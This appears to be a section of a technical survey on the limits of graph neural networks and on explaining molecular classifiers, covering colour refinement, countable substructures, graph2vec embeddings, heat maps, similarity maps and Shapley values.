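Xu and colleagues proved that no such network can separate two graphs with the same colour counts, as did Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018) in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*. Nodes with the same initial colour have the same initial vector. Suppose that after some round, any two nodes of the same colour also have the same vector. If two nodes share a colour after the next round, they also shared one before it, and their neighbours' colours matched, including repeats. Their own vectors and their neighbours' vectors therefore matched too, so the update gives both nodes the same new vector. Two graphs with the same colour counts thus end up with the same multiset of node vectors, and R returns the same prediction for both. When the network uses bond types, the same argument holds for a version of colour refinement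 that records them.

This limit holds for any parameters and any number of rounds, so adding layers does not remove it, as Bahi stresses. But it depends on each update using only the vectors of a node and its neighbours. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) sets out these assumptions and lists ways to break them, such as letting the update depend on how many triangles each edge belongs to.

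Many networks record less than the colours do. To match colour refinement, the update and the readout must give different outputs for different inputs. Xu and colleagues showed that sums followed by a suitable neural network can do this. Averaging the neighbours' vectors gives the same result for one oxygen neighbour as for two when there are no other neighbours, and taking the maximum in each coordinate gives the same result for a nitrogen with neighbours C, O and O as for one with neighbours C, C and O.

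A network that separates exactly the same graphs as colour refinement still stores the information differently. The subtree kernel gives every unfolding tree its own entry in φ and its own weight, whereas a network has a fixed number of coordinates that all the trees share. Xu and colleagues regard this sharing as an advantage because the network can learn to give similar trees similar vectors. This addresses the rigidity that Schulz and colleagues criticise, but individual coordinates no longer correspond to individual patterns.

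A network could have a coordinate that equals 10 at the nitrogen of every nitro group, 1 at the nitrogen of every amino group and 0 at all other atoms. If no molecule has ten or more amino groups, a sum of 23 over a molecule's atoms means that it has two nitro groups and three amino groups. The sum preserves both counts, but a linear classifier that uses it must give a nitro group exactly ten times the weight of an amino group. To use the two counts independently, the model needs a nonlinear function, and then neither group has a fixed weight. A trained network is unlikely to encode the counts this neatly, so its coordinates are usually harder to interpret.

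### Which patterns message passing can count

Chen and colleagues define a family of models as able to count a pattern if, for any two graphs with different counts of it, some model in the family gives the two graphs different outputs.

Their theorem from the first section means that message-passing networks cannot count induced occurrences of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. However, the networks can count stars (a central node with any number of neighbours attached) as subgraphs.

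The proof of the negative result starts with two copies of the pattern. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 of the pattern have no edge between them, and let 1′ and 2′ be the same nodes in the second copy. Graph A consists of the two copies with the extra edges 1–2 and 1′–2′. Graph B has the extra edges 1–2′ and 1′–2 instead. Graph B contains at least two induced occurrences of the pattern, since neither copy has gained an edge between its own nodes. Graph A contains none, because each copy has one edge too many and any other set of the right size takes nodes from both copies, which have no edge between them. However, nodes 2 and 2′ have the same colour, so node 1 gets the same colour whichever of them is its neighbour. The same holds for every other node, so colour refinement cannot separate A from B.

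If every pair of nodes in the pattern is joined by an edge, graph B is two unmodified copies of the pattern. Graph A is the same two copies with edges 1–2 and 1′–2′ replaced by 1–2′ and 1′–2. For the triangle, B is the pair of triangles and A is the six-node ring.

Whether message passing can count the O–N–O pattern in a nitro group depends on whether we count induced occurrences or subgraphs. It cannot count induced occurrences, because the pattern is connected and has three nodes. The construction that proves this uses two separate triangles, each with one nitrogen and two oxygens, and a six-membered ring of two nitrogens and four oxygens. A dataset of drug-like molecules is unlikely to contain either. But message passing can count O–N–O as a subgraph, because the pattern is also a star with nitrogen at its centre. A nitrogen with k oxygen neighbours contributes k(k − 1)/2 occurrences.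 The two counts differ only if the oxygens bond to each other, so they agree for ordinary molecules.

*On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues, 2018) identifies every pattern that colour refinement can count as a subgraph in unlabelled graphs. Apart from isolated nodes, these patterns are only stars and pairs of separate edges. Both counts depend only on how many neighbours each node has. For example, the number of stars with s outer nodes is the sum, over all nodes, of the number of ways to choose s neighbours. Colour refinement cannot count even four-node paths, of which the two triangles contain none and the ring contains six.

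The procedure is based on trees but cannot count a path, even though a path is a tree. The explanation involves homomorphisms, which are maps from a pattern to a graph that send edges to edges and preserve labels but may send two nodes to the same node. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) restates a theorem that Dvořák and, independently, Dell, Grohe and Rattan discovered. In its simplest case, two graphs have the same colours exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both.

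Counting subgraphs requires subtracting the homomorphisms that send two nodes to the same node. For a path of three nodes, the total number of homomorphisms is the sum of the squared degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. The number that fold the path onto a single edge is the sum of the degrees. In the ring these sums are 24 and 12. Each path is counted twice, once in each direction, so there are (24 − 12) / 2 = 6 paths. A path of four nodes can also fold into a triangle, with its two ends on the same node, and colour refinement does not determine the number of triangles.

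A pattern is therefore countable if none of its folded versions contains a cycle. *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width* (Neuen, 2023) proved the corresponding rule for stronger procedures that colour groups of nodes. *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters* (Lanzinger and Barceló, 2023) extended it to labelled graphs. Labels make more patterns countable because two nodes with different labels cannot fold together.

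| Pattern, counted as a subgraph | Countable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen with two oxygens | Yes | Folds only onto a single edge |
| Chain C–C–N–O | Yes | Cannot fold at all |
| Chain C–C–N–C | No | Its ends can meet and form a triangle |
| Chain C–C–N with two oxygens on the nitrogen | Yes | Only the oxygens can fold together |
| Ring of six carbons | No | Contains a cycle |
| Nitro group on a ring of six carbons | No | Contains a cycle |

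In theory, the network could therefore count nitro groups, but it could not correctly count nitro groups on rings in every possible graph.

The colours are more useful for countable patterns than the earlier example suggests. Lanzinger and Barceló proved that the number of times such a pattern occurs always equals a sum over the nodes of some function of each node's final colour. A linear classifier on the final colours can therefore give the exact count with some set of weights, though training may produce quite different ones.

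Colouring pairs of nodes instead of single nodes takes more time and memory, but it can count more substructures. Arvind and colleagues showed that, under the more powerful of the two definitions in use, the pair colours determine the number of cycles of up to seven nodes, including rings of six. *Beyond Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2024) compares four classes of network by the patterns whose homomorphisms they can count, which is more detailed than comparing only which graphs they can separate.

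### What a highlighted triangle means

Every message-passing network that classifies graphs without labels gives the same output for a graph of two separate triangles as for a ring of six nodes, so its output cannot depend on triangles in general. If an explanation method highlights a triangle, we therefore cannot conclude that the network predicted the class because the graph contains one.

The problem can also arise within a single graph. Morris and colleagues give the example of a graph made of a triangle and a square with no edge between them. All seven nodes have two neighbours, so they share a colour in every round and the network gives them identical vectors. Any importance score that depends only on those vectors must be the same for all seven. If a method marks only the triangle, the difference comes from the method rather than the vectors.

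Different graphs that receive the same colours appear to be rare in real datasets. Lanzinger and Barceló say that their theorems concern the worst case and that their counterexamples need not resemble graphs that occur in practice. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) tested popular benchmarks and found that on most of them, three rounds of colour refinement separate all or almost all of the graphs or nodes that differ. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) calculated the highest accuracy that a model limited to these colours could reach on each dataset, and concluded that the colours are almost all a model needs. If no two different graphs in a dataset share the same colours, then the colours determine everything about each graph in it, including its triangles.

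I think this objection defeats the claim that message passing can never detect triangles in practice.

Separating the graphs in one dataset does not show that a network has learned to recognise triangles, because the task may require only some other property that happens to occur with them.

Chen and colleagues trained networks to count patterns in random graphs, and GIN counted stars much more accurately than triangles. They divided the squared error by the variance of the true counts, so always guessing the average scores about 1. For stars with three outer nodes, GIN's best error was below 0.001 on both of their datasets. For triangles, it was 0.12 on graphs with randomly placed edges and 0.47 on random regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours. Without labels, all nodes of a regular graph share a colour, so the network can use only the number of nodes and the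 number of neighbours per node. GIN's partial success on these graphs probably came from those two numbers, since graphs with more neighbours per node tend to have more triangles.

In molecules, a correlate can even be exact. The number of rings in a connected molecule, as usually counted, equals the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. Message passing can count atoms and bonds, so GIN could have achieved its excellent score on detecting more than four rings without recognising any ring. An explanation that marks the ring atoms would look right to a chemist, but the network could be relying on totals to which every atom and bond contributes.

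Labels can also reveal rings. Many molecular datasets mark bonds as aromatic, and chemistry software assigns this mark partly because the atoms form a ring. A network can therefore use the mark to detect benzene rings without tracing the cycle. This works as well as recognising the ring itself on data prepared in the same way, but it would fail if someone opened the ring and left the marks in place.

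Without such labels, the limit affects real molecules too. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* shows pairs of different graphs from MUTAG that colour refinement cannot separate. Colour refinement also cannot separate decalin, two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, from bicyclopentyl, two five-membered carbon rings with a bond between them, because the ten carbons in each molecule fall into the same classes.

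| Class of carbon | Number in each molecule | Neighbouring carbons |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 2 | 1 junction, 2 near |
| Near | 4 | 1 junction, 1 far |
| Far | 4 | 1 near, 1 far |

Since the classes and their neighbours match, the colours agree in every round. Adding the hydrogens makes no difference, because carbons of the same class have the same number of them. A network whose input is only elements and single bonds must make the same prediction for both molecules about whether they contain a six-membered ring. The formula for the number of rings correctly gives 11 − 10 + 1 = 2 for both, but it does not give the size of the rings.

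When an explanation highlights a triangle, it shows at most that the output depends on the colours of the highlighted nodes and that those colours usually occur in triangles in this dataset. It does not show that the model recognises triangles. The explanation is still useful for predicting what the model will do with similar graphs, but it may be wrong for graphs where those colours and triangles do not occur together.

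Deleting an edge of a triangle is a poor way to check whether a network detects triangles. The deletion also changes how many neighbours two nodes have, and so their colours, which means the output may change even if the network cannot detect triangles. A better edit breaks triangles while preserving the colours. Suppose a graph contains two separate triangles, 1–2–3 and 1′–2′–3′, whose corresponding nodes have the same final colours. Replacing the edges 1–2 and 1′–2′ with 1–2′ and 1′–2, if neither new edge already exists, breaks both triangles. Every node still has neighbours of the same colours as before, so the network's output cannot change.

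## What graph2vec embeddings keep and lose

The Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel gives every colour its own entry in the feature map, which counts how often that colour occurs in the graph. *graph2vec* (Narayanan, Chandramohan and colleagues, 2017) instead summarises each graph's colours in a vector whose length the user chooses. A classifier trained on these vectors never receives the counts, so explaining its predictions requires mapping the vectors back to colours.

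### Graphs as documents, neighbourhoods as words

The method adapts doc2vec, which learns a vector for each document from the words it contains. In graph2vec, the graph is the document and the rooted neighbourhoods of its nodes are the words. Narayanan and colleagues call these words rooted subgraphs, but they find them by colour refinement, so each word is a colour. Training has five steps:

1. Run D rounds of colour refinement on all the graphs. The vocabulary is the set of all colours that occur in rounds 0 to D.
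2. Give each graph G a random vector v and each colour s a random vector u, all with d coordinates.
3. For every node and every round, take the node's colour and adjust the vectors so that the inner product v·u increases.
4. Draw k other colours at random and adjust the vectors so that their inner products with v decrease.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of passes through the data, then train an ordinary classifier on the graph vectors.

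With two rounds, nitroethane is a document of 15 words, one for each of its five atoms in each of rounds 0, 1 and 2. Eleven of these words are distinct.

Ideally, training would maximise the probability of each graph's words, where

Pr(s | G) = exp(v·u_s) / Σ exp(v·u_t)

and the sum runs over every colour t in the vocabulary. This sum is slow to compute for a large vocabulary, so step 4, called negative sampling, replaces it with a few random colours. Scherer and Liò (2020), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Graphs with Geo2DR*, write the resulting objective as

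Σ Σ n(G, s) × [log σ(v·u_s) + k × E log σ(−v·u_t)]

Here n(G, s) is the number of times colour s occurs in G, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and E is the average over randomly drawn colours t. The two sums run over all graphs and all colours. Training maximises this quantity, and the loss is its negative.

### Proportions instead of counts

The objective determines what a graph vector can record. Suppose that d is large enough for every inner product to take its best value. Setting the derivative for one graph and one colour to zero then gives

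v·u_s = log(share of s in G / share of s in the whole dataset) − log k

The inner product therefore measures how common a colour is in this graph compared with the dataset, regardless of the graph's size. A graph made of two separate copies of a molecule has the same share of each colour as a single copy, so both graphs have the same best vector. A single triangle, a pair of triangles and a ring of six also share a best vector if all their nodes have the same label. The subtree kernel can at least distinguish the single triangle from the other two, which have twice as many nodes.

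An embedding may keep some information about graph size if training stops early, since a larger graph receives more updates in each pass. But that information is not a reliable source of exact totals, such as the numbers of atoms and bonds used in the formula for counting rings.

Narayanan and colleagues draw the random colours only from those absent from the graph, so training always pushes the inner products of present colours up and those of absent colours down. With enough coordinates, the best vector separates present colours from absent ones and need not encode how often each occurs. The vector for TNT could then encode that the molecule contains a nitro group, but not that it contains three.

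### Settings and accuracy

Narayanan and colleagues tried between 16 and 4,096 coordinates, chose 1,024, and classified the embeddings with a support vector machine. They do not report the depth D, the number of random colours k or the number of passes for their benchmark tests. Scherer and Liò repeated the method with D = 2, k = 10 and up to 100 passes, using either 128 or 1,024 coordinates.

In the original tests, graph2vec reached 83% accuracy on MUTAG and the subtree kernel 81%. This two-point difference means little, because each test set contained only about 19 molecules and one molecule changes the accuracy by about five percentage points. On NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds tested against cancer cells, graph2vec reached 73% and the subtree kernel 80%. On 10,560 graphs of Android apps, graph2vec detected malware with 99% accuracy and the subtree kernel with 97%. Compressing the colours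 can therefore help or hurt, depending on the data.

### Why the coordinates have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to look for a coordinate of v that stands for nitro groups. The objective gives no reason to expect one. Take any invertible d × d matrix A, and replace every graph vector v by Av and every colour vector u by A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Then

(Av)·(A⁻ᵀu) = vᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀu = vᵀu = v·u

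Every inner product stays the same, and the loss depends on the vectors only through these products, so it doesn't change either. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) make this argument for word vectors in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, and it applies directly to graph2vec because the objective has the same form.

For example, take three invented colour vectors with two coordinates, and a matrix A that adds the second coordinate of v to the first.

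| Vector | Original | After the change | Inner product with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, v | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | |
| Nitro, u₁ | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Amino, u₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Chlorine, u₃ | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |

The second coordinate seems to stand for amino groups and chlorine in the original version, but to contrast amino groups with nitro groups after the change. Both versions fit the data equally well, and the random starting vectors influence which one training produces.

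The choice can also affect predictions. Support vector machine training favors short weight vectors, and stretching one coordinate changes which classifiers have them. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) warn of the same problem with words. Equally good solutions give different cosine similarities, so an arbitrary choice may make one method appear better than another.

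A penalty on the lengths of the vectors removes some of this freedom but still allows rotations, which mix the coordinates. Yrjänäinen and colleagues prove that fixing d of the colour vectors in advance, in any linearly independent directions, removes all of the freedom. In graph2vec, one could place the vectors of d selected colours along the coordinate axes, so that each coordinate of v equals its inner product with one selected colour's vector. However, someone has to select those colours, and the classifier's weights would refer only to them, even if other colours mattered just as much.

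### Reading a classifier through the colour vectors

The inner products v·u do not depend on A, so they are a better starting point than the coordinates. Suppose a linear classifier has the score f(G) = w·v + b. If w is a combination of colour vectors, w = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, then

f(G) = c₁(v·u₁) + c₂(v·u₂) + … + b

This looks like the linear classifier on pattern counts, with one term per colour. The coefficients also stay the same under a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A transforms the graph vectors, A⁻ᵀw gives the same predictions and is the same combination of the new colour vectors.

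However, the coefficients are not unique when the vocabulary has more colours than the vectors have coordinates. In the example, u₁ + u₂ = u₃, so many sets of coefficients give the same weight vector w = (2, 1). With b = 0, three of these sets divide the same score of 4 as follows.

| Description of w | Nitro | Amino | Chlorine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u₁ + u₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| u₁ + u₃ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
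| 2u₃ − u₂ | 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

The three descriptions give the same score for every graph, but the amino group raises the score in one, has no effect in another and lowers it in the third. No experiment on the classifier's outputs can distinguish them. This ambiguity comes from the compression into two coordinates, so new graphs embedded with the same colour vectors would not resolve it. New molecules could resolve the similar ambiguity that arose when every nitro group in the training data sat on a ring, because the data caused it.

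A convention such as requiring the smallest sum of squared coefficients selects one description, u₁ + u₃. This does not show that amino groups are irrelevant. Conversely, when there are fewer colours than coordinates, as may happen on a small dataset with 1,024 coordinates, part of w may lie at right angles to every colour vector and correspond to no combination of colours.

A more precise question, how the score would change if one colour occurred slightly more often in this graph, has a unique answer. Yrjänäinen and colleagues note that once one set of vectors is fixed, fitting a vector from the other set is a logistic regression. If that regression has a single solution, one can calculate how v, and therefore f(G), responds to a small change in one count. The answer does not depend on A or on how one describes w. But real edits change many counts at once, as with the nitrogen in nitroethane,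 and the calculation requires the colour vectors, which Scherer and Liò describe as "ultimately not used" after training.

### Learning without class labels

graph2vec trains its graph vectors without class labels. Narayanan and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the same vectors can serve several tasks and labels are often expensive. But it is a drawback for explanation. If a class depends on the presence of boron, and boron is rare, the colours that contain it contribute little to the loss. Training may use the available coordinates to describe common carbon neighbourhoods more accurately, and a classifier cannot recover any information about boron that the vectors omit.

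Tzeng and Wu (2019), in *Distributed, Egocentric Representations of Graphs for Detecting Critical Structures*, argue that a model should learn its representation together with the task, because the substructures that matter differ between tasks. They criticise both the subtree kernel and learned embeddings for not doing this. Ignoring the labels does more damage when a method also discards information, so the criticism is less convincing for the kernel. The kernel also computes its features without labels, but it keeps a separate count for every colour, so the labels can later determine the weight of each one.

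### Noise in deletion tests

One way to test whether a nitro group matters is to delete it and see whether the score changes. But graph2vec has no vector for the edited molecule. *Unsupervised Inductive Graph-Level Representation Learning via Graph-Graph Proximity* (2019) notes that graph2vec must be trained on the test graphs as well as the training graphs. Retraining with the edited molecule included would change all the vectors, so the old classifier would no longer apply.

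The alternative is to keep the colour vectors fixed and fit only a new v. Software for doc2vec does this from a random start with random negative samples, and its results vary. In *gensim.models.doc2vec.Doc2Vec.infer_vector produces different vectors for the same input*, Lima (2018) reported getting two different vectors for the same list of words. Training has the same problem. *Automated Cause Analysis of Latency Outliers Using System-Level Dependency Graphs* (2022) notes that identical graphs get similar but not identical graph2vec vectors.

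Suppose this randomness gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5, and deleting the nitro group truly lowers the score by 0.2. The difference between one run on the original molecule and one on the edited molecule has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which hides the effect. Averaging 50 runs for each molecule reduces that standard deviation to 0.1. The original molecule needs new runs too, because its training vector came from a different procedure. If the vocabulary is small enough, solving the logistic regression exactly, using all colours instead of a random sample, would remove this noise.

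Neither remedy helps with colours that are missing from the vocabulary. Replacing the nitrogen in nitroethane with carbon creates seven new colours. If none of them occurred in training, they have no vectors, and the new v depends only on the colours that remain. A change in the score may then reflect the new colours' lack of vectors rather than the loss of the nitrogen.

### Deep graph kernels and subgraph2vec

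Two related methods learn vectors for patterns but keep the pattern counts. Deep graph kernels, which Yanardag and Vishwanathan introduced in 2015, use

k(G, G′) = φ(G)ᵀMφ(G′)

where φ contains explicit counts and M records how similar the patterns are. Borgwardt and colleagues describe this as a simple reweighting of the original kernel. If M consists of the inner products of the pattern vectors, a support vector machine gives each pattern s the weight u_s·q, where q is the sum of the pattern vectors over all training graphs, weighted by the machine's coefficients. The score is then a sum of counts times weights, as in an ordinary linear classifier. The weights are not independent, though: two patterns with nearly the same vector must have nearly the same weight, whatever the labels suggest.

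In *subgraph2vec*, Narayanan, Chandramohan and colleagues (2016) object to how deep graph kernels learn these vectors. For Weisfeiler-Lehman features, that method treats all neighbourhoods of the same depth in a graph as related, even if they have nothing in common. Subgraph2vec instead defines a neighbourhood's context as the neighbourhoods of similar depth around adjacent nodes. The resulting vectors can be used to build M. The *subgraph2vec* and *graph2vec* papers report the following average accuracies, in per cent, using the same type of training/test split.

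| Method | Keeps explicit counts? | MUTAG | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtree kernel | Yes | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Deep subtree kernel | Yes | 83.0 | 80.3 |
| subgraph2vec | Yes | 87.2 | 78.1 |
| graph2vec | No | 83.2 | 73.2 |

Giving up the counts did not clearly improve accuracy on these two datasets, so a chemist who needs explanations has little reason to choose graph2vec here.

### Few studies of graph2vec explanations

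There is little published evidence on explaining graph2vec classifiers. Lanciano and colleagues used graph2vec only as a baseline and did not examine what its classifier relied on. It reached 72% accuracy on their brain networks of 101 children, compared with 86% for their own two features. Because graph2vec ignores which brain region each node represents, even a perfect explanation of that classifier would identify types of neighbourhood, not particular regions.

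The closest work, *DINE* (2023), interprets each dimension of a node embedding as a subgraph. A similar method for graph2vec could help explain one trained classifier, but its labels for the dimensions would not apply to a second training run.

General explanation methods don't use the embedding coordinates. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks* (Abrate, 2021) searches for a similar graph that the classifier assigns to a different class, and *GRAPHSHAP* (2022) also needs only the model's outputs. With graph2vec, any such method has to fit a new vector for each altered graph it tries, so it is subject to the same noise as deletion tests.

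## Recovering substructures from a trained kernel machine

A support vector machine trained on explicit pattern counts has one weight per pattern. But a collection of real molecules may contain thousands of patterns, and a chemist cannot tell from a list of that many weights which part of a particular molecule to change. Rosenbaum, Hinselmann and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting linear support vector machine models with heat map molecule coloring*, transferred the weights to a molecule's bonds and displayed them as colours.

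### Heat maps of molecules

The features in this method come from circular fingerprints, which describe the surroundings of each atom out to a growing distance, much as colour refinement does. A hash function, which turns any input into a number within a fixed range, gives each kind of surroundings a position in a long vector. The entry there is 1 if the molecule contains the pattern and 0 if it does not, however often the pattern occurs. The method has five steps:

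1. Compute the fingerprints of all training molecules, and store a dictionary that links each feature to the substructure behind it.
2. Discard features that occur fewer than three times, and train a linear support vector machine on the rest.
3. Compute the fingerprint of the molecule of interest again, and record which bonds each feature covers.
4. Give each bond b the score s(b) = Σ w(f), where the sum runs over all features f that cover the bond.
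5. Rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and colour the bonds from red (inactive) through orange to green (active).

Two different substructures sometimes receive the same position in the dictionary, which is called a hash collision. The model then has a single weight for both, so the heat map colours both. Rosenbaum and colleagues used about four million positions to make this rare, but many studies use only 1,024 or 2,048. With 1,024 positions, Riniker and Landrum (2013) found in *Similarity maps* that part of an amide group shared a position with part of a carbon chain, which changed the amide's colour in their picture. Doubling the number of positions did not separate the two.

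The rescaling in step 5 also affects the colours a reader sees. If the highest and lowest scores come from the whole training set, colours are comparable between molecules, but small differences within one molecule disappear. If they come from the molecule itself, those differences become visible, but every molecule has a green part and a red part, so even in a molecule made up entirely of toxic groups, the least toxic group would be red.

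Rosenbaum and colleagues tested 19 datasets. On the *Mutagenicity* collection, their classifier was 84% accurate, close to the limit set by the reliability of the laboratory test. They examined two molecules from this collection, both with a nitro group on a ring. The first is not mutagenic because it also contains a sulfonamide, a group known to cancel the effect. The heat map showed the nitro group in green and the sulfonamide in red, consistent with the known chemistry. It also showed part of the ring in red, probably because sulfonamides in this collection often sit on rings. In the second molecule, which is mutagenic, a ring with a chlorine atom was red even though it is harmless and has no protective effect, so red can mean either that a substructure counteracts toxicity or that it is irrelevant.

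For the enzyme protein kinase A, crystal structures provided an independent check. In two molecules that bind to the enzyme, the green areas included the rings that form hydrogen bonds with it. In one of these molecules, a nitrogen atom was also green, although the analysis software found no interaction there. Every active training compound with the same core contains this nitrogen, so its colour probably reflects the training set rather than the binding.

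The maps were less reliable where the model predicted poorly. Six molecules that bind to another protein, factor XIa, ranked between 3,127th and 11,762nd among about 15,000 compounds. When Rosenbaum and colleagues added the six to the training set, the colouring of five changed considerably. Adding molecules in this way is a useful test for any heat map, since a few extra molecules should not change the explanation of a well-supported prediction.

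### Why the largest weights mislead

Rosenbaum and colleagues first tried the simpler method of listing the features with the largest weights, selecting every feature whose weight was at least three standard deviations. Some of their models ranked a random active molecule above a random inactive one more than 90% of the time (an AUC above 0.9). Even for these models, the chance that a selected pattern was predictive on its own was below 0.3 on the training data and considerably lower on the test data.

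Part of the reason is that patterns work in combination. A nitro group is a weaker predictor by itself if a sulfonamide sometimes cancels its effect. The other reason is that fingerprints describe the same substructure several times. Suppose k features always occur together, and the model needs them to add a total of W to the score. As with the counts of "nitro" and "nitro on a ring" in the first section, the data determine only the sum of the weights, so the training penalty decides how to divide it. A support vector machine normally penalises the sum of squared weights, which equals

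Σ wᵢ² = W²/k + Σ (wᵢ − W/k)²

The second term is smallest when every weight is W/k. With W = 2 and k = 8, each feature gets a weight of 0.25. An unrelated feature with a weight of 0.5 would rank above all eight, although its effect is a quarter of their combined effect.

The penalty also favours substructures that produce many features. Suppose every nitro group in the data sits on a ring, and eight features describe the nitro group while two describe the ring. All ten always occur together, so each gets a tenth of the weight. Adding up the weights for each group then gives the nitro group 80% and the ring 20%, but the data contain no evidence for this ratio.

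Some linear classifiers penalise the sum of absolute weights instead. If W is positive, this sum is W for every split without negative weights, so the penalty is the same for all of them. The training procedure may keep one feature and set the other weights to zero, and which feature it keeps can depend on the software or on tiny differences in the data. The resulting list of features is short and looks easy to interpret, but a pattern missing from it may still be relevant.

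### What summing over atoms repairs and blurs

In the earlier comparison of nitroethane with propanoic acid, ranking the colours by contribution put the oxygens first, although only the nitrogen differs between the two molecules. The heat-map method corrects this by adding up, for each atom, the weights of all colour occurrences whose neighbourhoods include it. The table shows these sums for nitroethane.

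| Atom | Summed weight |
|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 1.00 |
| Each oxygen | 0.64 |
| Middle carbon | 0.57 |
| End carbon | 0.21 |

The nitrogen now ranks first, because the sum combines the weight that training had spread over eight colours. But the oxygens and the middle carbon still score more than half as much as the nitrogen because they are close to it, even though propanoic acid has these same atoms in the same places.

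The repair is complete only for the parts that all the redundant features cover. For example, two features might always occur together and need a total weight of 1, with the smaller one covering bond a and the larger one covering bonds a and b.

| How training splits the weight | Score of bond a | Score of bond b |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 1 | 0.5 |
| All on the small feature | 1 | 0 |
| All on the large feature | 1 | 1 |

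Bond a has the same score in every case, but bond b can be anything from irrelevant to as important as a, while the model's predictions stay the same. The edges of a coloured region are therefore less reliable than its centre. Scores at the centre are also biased upward, because more features cover it. If all 11 colours of nitroethane had equal weights, the nitrogen and the middle carbon would still score higher than the other atoms.

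The scores also don't add up to the prediction. The atom scores for nitroethane total 3.07, but the colours contribute only 0.86 to the classifier's score, because a colour that covers five atoms is counted five times in the atom total. Dividing each weight by the number of atoms or bonds covered would fix this. Rosenbaum and colleagues decided against it, partly because the maps looked smoother without the division, which makes them easier to read but isn't evidence that they are right, and partly because dividing reduces the influence of large fragments.

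Repeated patterns cause another discrepancy. TNT has three nitro groups, but a fingerprint that records only whether a pattern is present includes the nitro feature once. The heat map gives each group the feature's full weight, even though removing one group would leave the feature unchanged.

### Similarity maps

Heat maps need a weight for every feature, and many models do not have these weights. Riniker and Landrum instead delete all the fingerprint features that involve one atom, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They repeat this for each atom and draw the results as a contour map, with green where deletion lowers the output and pink where deletion raises it. The same procedure can show which atoms make two molecules similar.

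For a linear model, deleting these features lowers the score by exactly the sum of their weights, so a similarity map contains the same information as an atom-level heat map before rescaling. The procedure also works for other kinds of model because it needs only the model's output. Riniker and Landrum applied it to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They had trained the forest to recognise molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor, and the map highlighted a ring containing a nitrogen that forms an essential bond with the receptor.

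Deleting features from a fingerprint can affect the score differently from editing the molecule. In the two-molecule example, nitroethane scores 1. Removing the eight colours that involve the nitrogen lowers the score to 0, but replacing the nitrogen with carbon lowers it from 1 to −1, because the edit also introduces seven new colours. Deletion therefore captures only half the effect of the replacement, and the fingerprint it leaves describes no real molecule.

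Riniker and Landrum also divide each map's values by the largest one. For one molecule, the random forest gave a probability of 0.95, and the most important atom accounted for 0.66 of it. For another, the probability was 0.60, and the most important atom accounted for 0.37 of it. The strongest colour looks the same in both maps, so a reader needs the original numbers to compare them.

Deleting one atom at a time can miss a cause. If a model predicts mutagenicity whenever a molecule has a nitro group or an amino group, and a particular molecule has both, deleting an atom from either group doesn't change the prediction.

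### The Shapley value

The Shapley value deals with this by considering every combination of features. It comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are n features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are available. The Shapley value of feature i is

ψᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. In other words, add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all orders. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none.

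In the example with a nitro group and an amino group, whichever group is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

However, Shapley values do not undo weight-splitting. In a linear classifier where an unavailable feature counts as 0, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value. If eight redundant features split a weight of 2 equally and each has a value of 1, each still gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

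The calculation is also slow, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets and a fingerprint may have thousands of positions. The usual approximation, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the outputs. A trained model can't normally run with features missing, so KernelSHAP replaces them with values from training molecules.

### Exact values for two kernels

Some support vector machines allow a shortcut for calculating Shapley values. If two binary fingerprints have I features in common and D features that only one of them has, their Tanimoto similarity, the usual measure in chemistry, is I / (I + D), and their Gaussian similarity is exp(−D / 2σ²). Both depend only on how many features are shared or unshared, not on which ones. All shared features therefore have one Shapley value and all unshared features have another, so there are only two values to calculate for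 each training molecule in the model's formula. A feature's contribution to the prediction is the sum of its Shapley values for these molecules, each multiplied by that molecule's coefficient.

*Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel* (Feldmann and Bajorath, 2022) introduced SVETA, which computes exact Shapley values for models that use the Tanimoto kernel. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models* (Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath, 2023) introduced SVERAD, which does the same for the Gaussian kernel. A later paper, *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution*, covers four kernels.

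Mastropietro and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two fingerprints that share two features and differ in two others, with σ = 1. The similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.368. Each shared feature contributes 0.25 and each unshared feature −0.066, and the four contributions add up to the similarity.

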